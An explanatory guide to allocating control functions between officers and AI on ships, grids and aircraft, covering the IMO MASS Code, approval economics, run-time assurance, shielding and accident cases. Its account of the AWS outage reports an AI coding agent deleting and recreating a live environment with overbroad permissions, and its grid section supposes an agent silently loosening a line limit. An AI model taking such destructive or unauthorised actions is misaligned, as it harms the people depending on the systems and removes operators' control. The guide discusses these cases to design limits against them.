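The IMO's MASS Code uses the same four stages. Paragraph 4.7 defines a control action as "the acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of actions". Because of the "or", a system that performs only one of these stages performs a control action. Paragraph 4.2 defines "autonomous" equipment as equipment that determines control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. A reader who sees "autonomous" in a ship's papers therefore can't tell from that word which stages the machine performs.

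Paragraph 8.6.2 requires more detail. For each mode of operation, the owner should identify:

- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated
- how the owner has allocated them to "agents", the Code's word for people or software that perform or supervise control actions
- who or what supervises them
- where each agent is, on board or ashore
- which other systems and personnel take part

Software can thus supervise software under the Code, though always under a human master.

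The owner enters the main points in a record attached to the ship's certificate. The model form has a table for each phase of the voyage, with columns for the function, the mode, who performs the function and who supervises it, but none for the four stages. The stages fit best in the *task allocation summary*, a separate document that the flag state approves and that accompanies the record. In annex 1, IMO specifies that the summary should cover normal, abnormal and emergency situations and focus on control actions. It should also let the flag state evaluate each operator's workload and the support they will get in thinking it through.

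The flag state should take the summary into account when it sets the minimum crew, and the owner should use it to train the crew. An owner who later changes the assumptions behind the summary should submit it again. If the owner overstates what the machine does, the flag state may approve a smaller crew that then cannot cope.

### A cargo ship, stage by stage

The following table shows one way to divide four functions between the officers and the AI on the coastal cargo ship, in normal conditions with one officer on watch. Another company could reasonably divide them differently.

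| Function | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage plan | AI collects charts, forecasts and notices; officer adds local knowledge | AI checks depth, traffic and fuel; officer reviews | AI proposes; master approves | AI follows the approved plan within set limits |
| Lookout | Cameras and radar; officer by sight and hearing | AI and officer each identify vessels separately | Either can report a vessel; only the officer can dismiss one | AI shows each vessel on the display; officer can add one by hand |
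| Collision avoidance | AI uses all vessels from the lookout | AI calculates the risk and possible turns | AI chooses a turn within a set distance of the track; officer can cancel it | AI steers; officer can take the wheel |
| Starting a generator | Fixed controller measures demand; engineer marks generators under repair | Fixed controller compares demand with supply | Fixed controller | Fixed controller starts the generator, unless an engineer has locked it |

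For the voyage plan, the deciding stage is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, as the Code requires. For collision avoidance, it is at level 7 if the system turns and informs the officer, and at level 6 if the system announces the turn and waits, say, half a minute for a veto. In open water there is usually time for a veto.

The lookout is the function a company is most likely to assign wrongly. The table lets either the officer or the AI report a vessel because the two miss different things, and avoiding a boat that turns out not to exist usually does less harm than a collision. If the system could overrule the officer's sighting, the ship would lose the benefit of two lookouts. The officer also needs a way to enter the unlit boat into the collision avoidance system, which would otherwise steer as if the boat did not exist.

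Starting a generator doesn't require AI, and a fixed controller is the better choice because engineers can test it thoroughly. However, the controller's sensors may not detect whether someone is working on the machine. Paragraph 24.2.7 of IMO's Code calls for measures that prevent automatic or remote starts while authorised people are operating or servicing the equipment. A physical lock that the engineer controls is one such measure.

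A company should then consider the functions in the table together as well as one by one. The NRC guide requires applicants to do this for everything allocated to the staff, because functions that are reasonable separately can interfere with each other. It also requires them to count the work of monitoring automatic functions, detecting their failures and taking over. In the table, the lone officer keeps a lookout, supervises the turns, checks what the AI has identified and may also have to answer an engine alarm. If the officer has to do all of this at once during the worst ten minutes of the watch, the allocation fails, even if each assignment is reasonable on its own.

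The owner needs two more tables, for abnormal and emergency situations. When a camera fails, for instance, the officer has to do more of the lookout herself and the collision avoidance system has less data, so she may have to decide on the turns too. Under the NRC guide, applicants keep the analysis current until the plant closes. New automation can make previously separate systems share a controller, power supply or network, so one fault can affect several rows of the table.

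### When an officer's approval is worth requiring

In several cells of the table, the company could either require an officer's approval or let the AI act. Approval takes time, and it helps only if officers notice the mistakes. Comparing the expected costs of the two arrangements shows what the choice depends on. For each proposal, let:

- *a* be the chance that the AI's proposal is wrong
- *h* be the *catch rate*, the share of wrong proposals that officers stop in time
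- *C* be the cost of a wrong action
- *D* be the cost of the delay while the officer decides
- *f* be the share of right proposals that officers refuse by mistake
- *F* be the cost of such a refusal

Approval prevents a loss when the AI is wrong and the officer catches it, which saves *a·h·C* on average. It costs *D* every time. It also costs *F* whenever the AI is right, which has a chance of 1 − *a*, and the officer refuses anyway. Approval therefore pays when

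a·h·C > D + (1 − a)·f·F

Suppose officers must approve each of the AI's proposals, 2% of the proposals are wrong, and officers catch 60% of the wrong ones. A wrong action costs 500,000, and the delay for approval costs 1,000 per proposal. Officers also refuse 5% of right proposals, at a cost of 10,000 each. Approval then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 500,000 = 6,000 per proposal and costs 1,000 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 1,490, so it is worth requiring. If officers catch only 10% of the wrong proposals, approval saves 1,000 and still costs 1,490. Approval breaks even when officers catch about 15% of the wrong proposals.

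| Case (all figures illustrative) | Approval saves | Approval costs | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6,000 | 1,490 | Yes |
| Catch rate falls from 60% to 10% | 1,000 | 1,490 | No |
| AI improves, from 2% wrong to 0.4% | 1,200 | 1,498 | No |
| Catch rate of 10%, but a delay costs only 50 | 1,000 | 540 | Yes |

The last case resembles a voyage plan that the master reads hours before departure. Waiting does almost no harm at that point, so even a poor check is worth having. Waiting before an avoidance turn, however, may cause the collision that the turn was meant to prevent. The MASS Code's rules are consistent with the formula here, since they require the master's approval for the plan but not for each turn.

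A better AI makes approval less valuable, as the third case shows. Officers who see very few mistakes may also stop looking for them, in which case *a* and *h* fall together. A company that introduced approval when the system was new should recalculate periodically, using measured catch rates.

The formula can also compare approval with a veto. Suppose the officer has a short time to cancel each action, and she catches 40% of the wrong ones because she doesn't have to respond. The delay costs 100, and she refuses 2% of right proposals. The veto saves 4,000 and costs 296 in total, a gain of 3,704 per proposal. Approval is better in the starting case, where it gains 4,510. If its delay costs 2,000 instead of 1,000, it gains only 3,510 and the veto is better.

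### What the formula omits

The formula's most serious omission is irreversible harm. Suppose one AI makes a mistake costing 500,000 in 2% of its proposals, and another makes a mistake costing 1 billion once in 100,000 proposals. Both have an expected loss of 10,000 per proposal, so the formula treats them almost identically. At a catch rate of 10%, approval isn't worth its cost for either. But the company can pay for the dented hulls caused by the smaller mistakes, while the larger mistake might kill hundreds of people or bankrupt the company, and there may be no second proposal to learn from.

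For such a function, a failed test shows that the officer is a poor safeguard, but the AI may still need one. The formula compares only the AI acting with approval and the AI acting alone, and a company can reject both. It might instead put a fixed limit between the AI and the equipment, require a second, independent check, or keep the function away from the AI altogether. When harm can't be undone, a company should consider these options first and use the formula only for what is left.

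Averages can also mislead when the AI and the officer both do badly in the same conditions, such as fog. The officer is then least likely to catch the AI's mistakes when they are most frequent. If a company measures the catch rate on clear days and applies it to every voyage, it will overestimate the benefit of requiring the officer's approval. It should calculate the benefit separately for fog and clear weather, and may find that approval is worth requiring in only one of them.

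The formula also treats each function separately. An officer who gets two approval requests an hour can study them, but with forty she will start approving them without checking, and adding one more lowers the catch rate for all the others. It also leaves out some effects. For example, making decisions keeps an officer familiar with the situation, and she will need that familiarity if she has to take over.

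Finally, the formula doesn't account for who bears the losses. The owner bears most of the cost of delay, while the fishing boat's crew would suffer much of the harm from a collision. An owner who counts only the company's losses will set *C* too low and drop approvals that other people would want to keep. A company can also commit the opposite abuse by keeping an approval that catches almost nothing, which makes the officer a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. In that case, the company should either improve the officer's chances of catching errors or stop calling the step approval.

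### The dispute over dividing the work

Lists, levels and stages all rest on the assumption that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. Sidney Dekker and David Woods challenged this in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). ("MABA-MABA", from "men are better at, machines are better at", is a common nickname for the Fitts list.) They argue that automation changes the work itself, giving people new tasks, new things to learn and new ways to fail, which designers often don't foresee. They therefore consider how people and machines will work together a more important question than how much to automate.

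For example, the camera system gives the officer on lookout new tasks. She still watches the sea, but she also has to watch a display, learn which waves the system mistakes for boats, and judge whether an alert deserves her attention. Dividing up the original lookout tasks would not have revealed these new ones. The NRC guide partly meets the objection by requiring applicants to count monitoring and takeover as work, but applicants can only count the new tasks they have thought of. A company therefore has to watch officers use the system, in a simulator and then at sea, and be willing to change the allocation.

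Dickerson and colleagues surveyed what other researchers had done about such problems since 1983. The first version of their review, which Dickerson and colleagues posted on 9 December 2025 before peer review, starts from 8,729 works and ends with 123:

- More than 39% of these used purely qualitative methods, which describe possible divisions of work without measuring them, and nearly 25% used quantitative ones. Quantitative methods had not become significantly more common over time.
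- Most of the qualitative frameworks descended from a scale of levels, a model of stages, or both.
- The works overwhelmingly favoured moderate automation, at levels 5 and 6, and many warned against automating everything that a machine could do.
- Of the 123 works, 111 discussed how to keep people involved. All of these preferred a division of work that changes with the situation over a fixed one, and most wanted a person to control the changes.

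This unanimity deserves some suspicion because the reviewers counted what other authors recommend, and a hundred authors who build on the same two models can easily agree. To keep the work manageable, the reviewers also dropped every search term that returned more than 1,000 results, a number they attribute to the breadth of topics such as function allocation itself. They then searched the reference lists of the works they had kept and added 44 more, but this method tends to find works that the first group already agreed with or at least knew about. The review is good evidence of what specialists believe, but weaker evidence that level 5 or 6 is safest on a particular ship.

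The preference for changing divisions also raises the question of who may change them. In one study in the review, a robot and a person assembled a device together. When the person slowed down or made too many errors, the method gave more of the work to the robot until the person recovered. On a bridge, the same design would let software relieve an officer of part of her watch because it rated her as too slow. The software would then hold the right to change who operates a function, which is a larger grant of authority than any single cell in the table. A company can get much of the benefit by letting the system offer to take a task and the officer accept. The NRC's own guidance does not adequately cover systems that reassign tasks themselves. Dickerson and colleagues note that an earlier report found it insufficient on what should trigger a change and on how operators' roles shift.

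*Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson and colleagues, presents a method for designing how people and machines work together. For each task, designers list the abilities it needs, then record who could perform it, how reliably, and who could help. An *interdependency* exists wherever one party needs the other's help or would do better with it. The equipment must support these interdependencies by letting each party see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it.

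On the night watch, the camera is more reliable at tracking thirty lit vessels and the officer may be better at noticing one dark shape, so each can help the other. The display should therefore show which vessels the system is taking into account and any planned turn before it begins. The officer should be able to mark the dark shape so that the system avoids it. A designer who listed the lookout only as "shared" would have no reason to build these features.

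Johnson's team used the method and came first in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which 26 teams controlled a simulated robot through disaster-response tasks. The result is encouraging, but a contest cannot separate the method's effect from the team's skill, and the simulation put nobody at risk. A company using the method must still allocate functions, because a flag state needs to know who decides and who supervises. An owner can combine allocation with the method by adding to each shared cell of the table what the officer must be able to see, predict and change. If the designers cannot provide these abilities, the function should not be shared in that way.

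## Setting the AI's limits and its fallback

On the coastal cargo ship, the AI may choose avoidance turns within a set distance of the planned track. The owner still has to build that limit into the equipment, because a limit written only in the standing orders works only while an officer is watching for it. The navigation system needs to measure the distance from the track and respond when a turn would exceed the limit. The owner also has to decide what the ship does when the only safe turn is outside the limit.

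### The limits of one system and of the whole ship

IMO's MASS Code separates the limits of a single system from the limits of the ship. A system's *operational design domain* is the range of conditions in which it can operate as intended. For a camera lookout, this might be visibility above one mile, wind below 35 knots and at least two of three cameras working (illustrative figures). Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, a system should be able to detect whether it is inside its domain. This is difficult for a camera lookout because it cannot count the vessels it misses, so the owner may need a separate instrument to measure visibility.

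The *operating envelope* covers the whole ship with the AI in its assigned role. Under paragraph 8.3.1.2, it includes the area and its traffic, the weather, the limits for each mode of operation and the division of tasks between people and machines. Lloyd's Register, a British classification society, likewise defines the envelope as the design domain plus the configuration of systems, changes of state and the allocation of tasks. A ship can therefore leave its envelope while every machine works perfectly, for example if the envelope assumes an officer on the bridge and she has gone below to fight a fire.

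Suppose fog takes the cameras outside the conditions they were designed for. The owner has foreseen this, and the envelope allows the ship to continue on radar at 8 knots with a second officer on the bridge. The ship is then in a *degraded state*, but still inside its envelope. If the radar fails too, the ship leaves its envelope and should enter a *fallback state*, which the owner has defined and tested in advance. In that state, it might slow to the lowest speed at which the rudder still works while the officers steer by hand and sound fog signals. If the engine then stops and the ship drifts toward rocks, the fallback has failed and the crew should turn to a *contingency plan*, with anchors, tugs and a distress call. Under the Code, a ship is in an "unsafe state" if failures have taken it outside its envelope and it has not reached a fallback state.

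Paragraph 9.6.2 describes a fallback state as continuing at a reduced level of performance, so the ship need not stop. This sounds much like a degraded state. The difference depends on what the owner wrote in the envelope, so two ships moving through the same fog at 5 knots could be in different states. An owner could keep most situations from counting as fallbacks by writing a very wide envelope. A flag state can prevent this by asking for evidence that the ship is safe in every degraded state the envelope includes.

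The crew also has to know which state the ship is in. Paragraph 13.4.1 gives examples of when an alert should be raised, including when a critical system is about to leave its design domain, when the ship detects that it needs a fallback, and when it cannot enter one.

### Acting while recovery is still possible

Engineers often cannot test a complex controller well enough to trust it alone. Under *run-time assurance*, they let it act but surround it with simpler parts that they can test. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes three such parts: a monitor that checks for an approaching breach of a safety limit, a verified back-up controller that continuously computes a safe response, and decision logic that selects which controller's command reaches the equipment. For example, Auto GCAS keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, using as its back-up a fixed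 manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The complex controller there can be a human pilot, so the same arrangement can limit officers as well as AI.

According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller that performs well in a wide range of conditions, alongside a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older and simpler 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the older design's envelope.

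The back-up has to take over before the limit, at the edge of the region from which it can still recover. Suppose a learned controller moves fuel between a ship's tanks, and no tank may be more than 95% full. The level can rise by at most 1.5 percentage points a minute. The monitor needs one minute to detect a problem, and the valve takes four minutes to shut (all figures illustrative). The back-up must act at

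limit − fastest rise × (time to detect + time to shut) = 95 − 1.5 × (1 + 4) = 87.5%

If the monitor triggered only at 95%, the level could rise by another 7.5 points and the tank would overflow. If an officer had to shut the valve by hand, the trigger would have to be lower still, because her takeover time would add to the five minutes.

The result depends on accurate figures. If the crew starts a second pump and the level rises at 3 points a minute, a back-up that acts at 87.5% acts too late, because the level could rise by 15 points before the valve shuts. If the gauge reads 2 points low, the back-up acts when the tank is really 89.5% full, and the level can reach 97%. The owner should subtract the largest likely gauge error from the trigger, and recalculate it whenever someone changes the pumps or finds that the valve has slowed.

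The formula uses the fastest possible rate of rise because the learned controller could speed up the pump at any time. Using the present rate of 0.5 points a minute would put the trigger at 92.5%, but if the pump then sped up, the tank could fill completely before the valve shut. The higher trigger is safe only if something outside the learned controller holds the pump at the lower rate.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a rule for switching to the back-up controller. At each step, a filter predicts the system's next state under the complex controller's command. If that state is safe, the command passes unaltered, and if not, the back-up's command replaces it. A safe state has to be one the system can recover from. A tank that is 94% full is under its limit, but if it is filling at the fastest rate, nobody can shut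 the valve before it passes that limit.

The monitor also needs its own gauge. If it shares one with the learned controller and that gauge sticks at 80%, both get the same wrong reading. Under paragraph 7.9 of the MASS Code, protective measures should take into account events that affect several systems at once and should consist mainly of independent layers.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that many plants now have several controllers with separate functions, and that engineers cannot simply add a back-up to each. On the ship, for example, shutting the fuel valve could interfere with another controller that is moving the same fuel to keep the ship upright. The paper proposes giving each controller a contract that states what it may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return. The monitors check these contracts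 while the system runs.

### Shielding a learned controller

A designer can also use *shielding*, which blocks the learned controller's unsafe actions and leaves it free to choose among the rest.

The best-known industrial case of a learned controller working within such limits is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, built a system that recommended settings for people to apply. It cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a newer version, announced in August 2018, that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, this version took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of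 actions would affect energy use. It sent the best combination that met its safety constraints to the data centre, where the local control system verified the actions before carrying them out, according to Cooling Post. ITOps Times counted eight safety mechanisms, and operators continued to supervise.

Google published little about how the checks worked, but a later version is better documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how the approach was adapted for a university campus and for a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by reward, and this controller received a higher reward when the cooling plant used less energy in a five-minute step.

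The controller had two kinds of limit. The first applied to its own settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water, and the controller could guarantee these limits because it chose only from settings within the allowed range. The second applied to the plant's response, such as how far a measured temperature would rise, which the controller had to predict. At each step it sampled 100,000 possible actions and used a group of neural networks to predict their effects. It discarded any action whose predicted effect, plus a margin for how much the networks' predictions differed, would break a limit. The building's own control system then ran separate safety checks and could change the chosen action before it reached the equipment.

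Luo's team could not guarantee limits of the second kind, because the shield fails when the prediction is wrong. They could accept this because small violations were permissible in these buildings. A company cannot assume the same for a reactor or a ship in a channel, where it would need a larger margin or a back-up that does not depend on the learned prediction. The team also retrained the networks every day on the latest data, so the controller in service always differed slightly from the one engineers had tested the week before, while the building's own checks on it stayed the same.

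The team measured the savings by alternating daily between the learned controller and the existing rule-based one. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and about 13% less in the mixed building. These measurements come from live equipment, though several of the researchers worked for the companies that had built the systems.

Little public evidence has followed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the evidence for commercial cooling as two live experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". It does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source. Luo and colleagues, who are in a position to know, describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres, which is some evidence that the data centres use reinforcement learning. For someone setting limits,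 whether the system is reinforcement learning matters less than the final check by equipment the AI did not control.

### Authorising a goal as well as actions

A shield works well when designers can list the possible actions in advance, which they cannot do for a language-model agent. In their A-CPES proposal, Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent pursues a goal, while existing grid authorisation covers only single actions such as an order, an operating step or a setting. An agent could take a series of individually permitted steps and reach a result nobody authorised. They propose authorising four further things before the agent starts.

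The first is the *problem family*, the set of problems the agent may pose. A dispatcher might let it work out which generators' output to raise or lower over the next four hours so that no line is overloaded. The same authorisation would exclude any problem in which disconnecting customers is an option, even if that is the cheapest answer.

The *relaxation set* lists the constraints that the agent may loosen when a problem has no solution. Suppose a line may carry 1,000 megawatts, and on a hot afternoon no plan meets demand within that limit (illustrative figures). The agent might raise the limit to 1,100 in its own version of the problem and find a plan that puts 1,060 on the line. A shield that checks the plan against that version will pass it, even though nobody authorized the agent to raise the limit. Zhang's team therefore wants an external veto layer that checks the problem before anyone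 solves it. The dispatcher could, for instance, let the agent reduce spare generating capacity by 5% for half an hour but never change a line's limit.

Grid operators also need to limit the path an agent takes to a solution. The paper calls this limit the *trajectory envelope*. Suppose an agent has to take a line out of service for repair. Before the first switch and after the last one, the grid can survive the loss of any single element. But if the agent opens the old line before it closes the replacement, a third line carries too much power for three minutes. A check of the final state alone would miss this overload, so the envelope requires every intermediate state to stay within limits too.

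The *commitment quota* limits what the agent may promise to others. An agent might promise 50 megawatts from one battery to its own control area while another agent, to which it has delegated some negotiations, promises the same 50 megawatts to a neighbour. The two promises add up to 100 megawatts of reserve, but only 50 are available. A quota could cap the agent's promises at 40 megawatts, and the paper adds a ledger that ties each promise to one physical resource.

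The paper also sets an order for granting these powers. An agent that only advises gets a problem family. At the next level, it may pose problems with relaxed constraints but not carry out the results. It gets a trajectory envelope and a quota only after that. The grid company should recheck the settings whenever the agent's memory or tools change. Zhang and colleagues would keep agents out of the protection circuits that act within milliseconds or seconds, where engineers need behaviour they can test and repeat exactly.

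The paper's proposal is conceptual. It reports no experiment and offers its account of how agents fail as predictions for others to test. The relaxation set looks especially hard to write, because three changes that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. The least persuasive claim is that a company gains little unless it hands over the whole loop of work, from interpreting the goal to remembering the result. RTE's agent, which loads a network model and lists the violations, could save an engineer time without negotiating with anybody, so a company can adopt the first authorisation alone.

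### The outage at Amazon Web Services

A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, shows what can happen when an agent has wider permissions than its task requires, though the Financial Times and Amazon explain the outage differently. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran. Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report*, also citing the newspaper, adds that employees said the company often gave AI tools the same permissions as human operators. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval,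 which Amazon would normally require.

Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Since the outage, the company has required a colleague's review for access to live systems. Amazon also calls the claim that a second outage affected AWS entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

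The two accounts of the December outage are compatible on the question of permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary tool with the same access could have caused the same damage, but an engineer would have had to think of deleting the environment and then decide to do it, while an agent trying to finish a task may try whatever its permissions allow. No independent investigation has established whether an engineer would have made the same choice. In either case, repairing a fault rarely requires permission to delete the whole environment, and a company could have authorised the repair without allowing the deletion.

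Limits on an agent's commands do not stop an engineer from acting on its bad advice, because the engineer uses their own permissions. In a later statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon reported that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents prepared for a meeting first cited AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that this reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon maintains that AI was not the cause.

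### What tight limits cost

Owners may object that limits like these waste performance they paid for. The fuel tank's limit is 95%, but the controller can use it only up to 87.5%. Part of this loss comes from the slow back-up. A valve that shuts in one minute instead of four would raise the trigger to 95 − 1.5 × 2 = 92%, giving the controller 4.5 more percentage points without any loss of safety. The cooling trials saved energy with their constraints in place, although nobody measured how much more the controller would have saved without them.

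A limit can also be set too close to normal operation. If routine transfers take the tank to 87%, small variations will make the back-up shut the valve several times a week when nothing is wrong, until someone raises the trigger to stop the interruptions. Retraining the controller to stay below, say, 84% is better than raising the trigger. The owner should record every time the back-up acts, since a rising number may also mean that the controller is getting worse. Where the limit prevents irreversible harm, the owner should accept the disruption.

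Some limits can reduce safety. Suppose the system may take the ship no more than half a mile from the track, but the only turn that avoids a collision would take it a full mile away. With a hard block, the ship would stay within its limit and hit the other vessel. The owner should block an action only when it is dangerous in itself, such as turning into water too shallow for the ship. When leaving the track is merely unusual, the system should call the master, as for any long detour, and continue to avoid the collision. Under paragraph 16.4.3, the turn should still not create another situation with an intolerable risk.

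### When stopping is dangerous

If an owner makes "stop" the fallback everywhere, it will cause accidents in some places. A ship can stop and wait in open water, but not in a narrow channel, because it soon loses the flow of water past its rudder and can no longer steer. If a one-knot current is carrying it toward a bank 100 metres away, it will run aground in a little over three minutes (illustrative figures). It may also block a larger ship behind it that cannot stop in time.

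In paragraph 8.4.4, IMO says that being in a fallback state should not bring an intolerable risk, and that a ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time, depending on the risk assessment. In the channel, the first fallback might be to continue along the track at the lowest speed that still allows steering, with a simple autopilot or an officer at the wheel, until the water widens. The second might be to drop anchor. The two are independent only if the crew can still release the anchor after a power failure that disables the rudder.

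The crew has to prepare both fallbacks before the ship enters the channel, because nobody can clear an anchor and get someone to the bow in three minutes. The owner can write this into the operating envelope by barring the ship from entering under automatic control until both are ready. The entrance is then the last point at which recovery is still possible, as 87.5% is for the tank. A ship with nobody aboard may also have to hold its fallback for hours. If it loses communication after a security incident, paragraph 12.6.3 calls for it to stay in a suitable fallback state until it has a secure link again.

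On a power grid, the equivalent of stopping is for the agent to issue no more orders and leave the last approved plan in force. That gives the dispatchers time, but only until demand departs from what the plan assumed. Stopping halfway through a switching sequence is worse, because the grid may then be in a state that is safe for only a few minutes. For each step, the dispatchers therefore need a prepared order that either completes the sequence or reverses it.

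## Deciding who prevails when officer and machine disagree

Suppose the coastal ship's navigation system starts a turn to starboard and the officer turns the wheel to port. The rudder can follow only one of them, so the owner has to decide beforehand which. There are three options:

- **The officer always prevails.** An airline pilot, for example, can disconnect the autopilot at any time.
- **The machine prevails in stated cases.** A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement passes its limit, without asking the operators.
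- **The machine resists but yields to force.** Some cars turn the steering wheel against a driver who drifts out of lane, and the driver can overcome this by holding the wheel firmly.

Accident investigators have found people wrongly overruling machines and machines wrongly overruling people, so the choice has to depend on the function.

### When people overruled a machine that was right

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so the reactor began to lose water. After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and injected cooling water. The operators let them run for two or three minutes, then stopped one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

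No instrument showed the water level in the reactor itself, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that normally holds some steam. That level was high, and their training had warned them never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling pumps. The low pressure that had started the pumps was evidence of a leak, but the misleading light that Elish describes had led them to think the valve was closed. It took them more than two hours to isolate the leak, and by then much of the core had been without water long enough to melt. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

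Designers of reactor protection systems make a shutdown easier to start than to stop. A typical system has several separate measuring channels and shuts the reactor down when two of them indicate that a shutdown is needed. Operators can also shut the reactor down by hand at any time, but they cannot easily prevent an automatic shutdown. Once a protective action has started, it runs to completion, and operators have to act deliberately to reverse it.

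Operators at Three Mile Island had the power to override the automatic emergency cooling and used it too early. Within weeks, the NRC told operators of similar plants to keep the emergency cooling pumps running until certain conditions were met, including that the cooling water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Operators could still override the automatic system, but they now needed evidence other than the pressuriser level.

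The collision at Überlingen in southern Germany involved two crews, a controller and a machine. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. Both had TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders. If a collision is likely, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

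- 43 seconds before the collision, the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly.
- At 36 seconds, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilots were just starting down. The Boeing's pilot began his descent about two seconds later.
- At 29 seconds, the controller repeated his instruction. He then gave the other aircraft's position as ahead to the right, when it was on the left.
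- At 13 seconds, the Boeing crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller did not hear it.
- At 8 seconds, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster.

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died. The controller was working alone at two workstations. His telephone lines were out of order, and a visual collision alert had been switched off without his knowledge. He did not know what TCAS instructions either crew had received. A copilot in the Tupolev, who had no official duties on that flight, twice pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the pilot in command trusted the controller. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS, but another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions.

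The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would probably have passed safely beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft would probably also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. When several parties can act on the same hazard, they all need the same rule of precedence.

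Specialists had already seen this problem. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) when the aircraft collided. The bulletin describes five events in which crews responded badly to TCAS and reduced safety. In one, a controller had given an instruction opposite to the system's. After the collision, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller tells them, unless it is too dangerous to comply. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) now agrees, according to the pilots' website Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. The investigators also wanted TCAS to send its commands to controllers automatically, so that a controller would not unknowingly contradict them.

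### When the machine was wrong

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false values. Two minutes later the aircraft pitched sharply down, throwing people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but it had no effect for almost two seconds. A second, weaker pitch-down followed within three minutes, and this time the stick had no effect for almost three seconds. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

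Each of the three units measured the angle at which air met the wing, which becomes too steep before a stall. The flight computers compared the three values and normally used the average from units 1 and 2. If either value differed too much from the others, the computers held the last good figure for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next reading. On this flight, unit 1 sent a second false value just as the 1.2 seconds ended. In the investigators' simulation, unit 1 gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall.

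The captain had more information about the situation than the computers did. He had seen the airspeed and altitude on his display fluctuate, and had received warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. Nothing else indicated a stall, so he was flying by other instruments. But none of the messages reported a problem with the flight controls.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, and the designers had also limited the stall protection near the ground. Below 500 feet, it could act only after the computers had detected a steep angle for two seconds, longer than this kind of false signal could last. Airbus has since redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to ATSB (2011).

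Boeing's 737 MAX had a simpler fault with far worse results. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS used one angle sensor at a time, though the aircraft had two. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS started again if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after they released the switches.

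On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, one sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigators, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea about 12 minutes after take-off. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The day before, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely by using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the tail.

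The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used those switches in March 2019. But the switches disabled the pilots' own electric trim as well, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to move the tail with the manual wheel. They turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. The two accidents killed 346 people.

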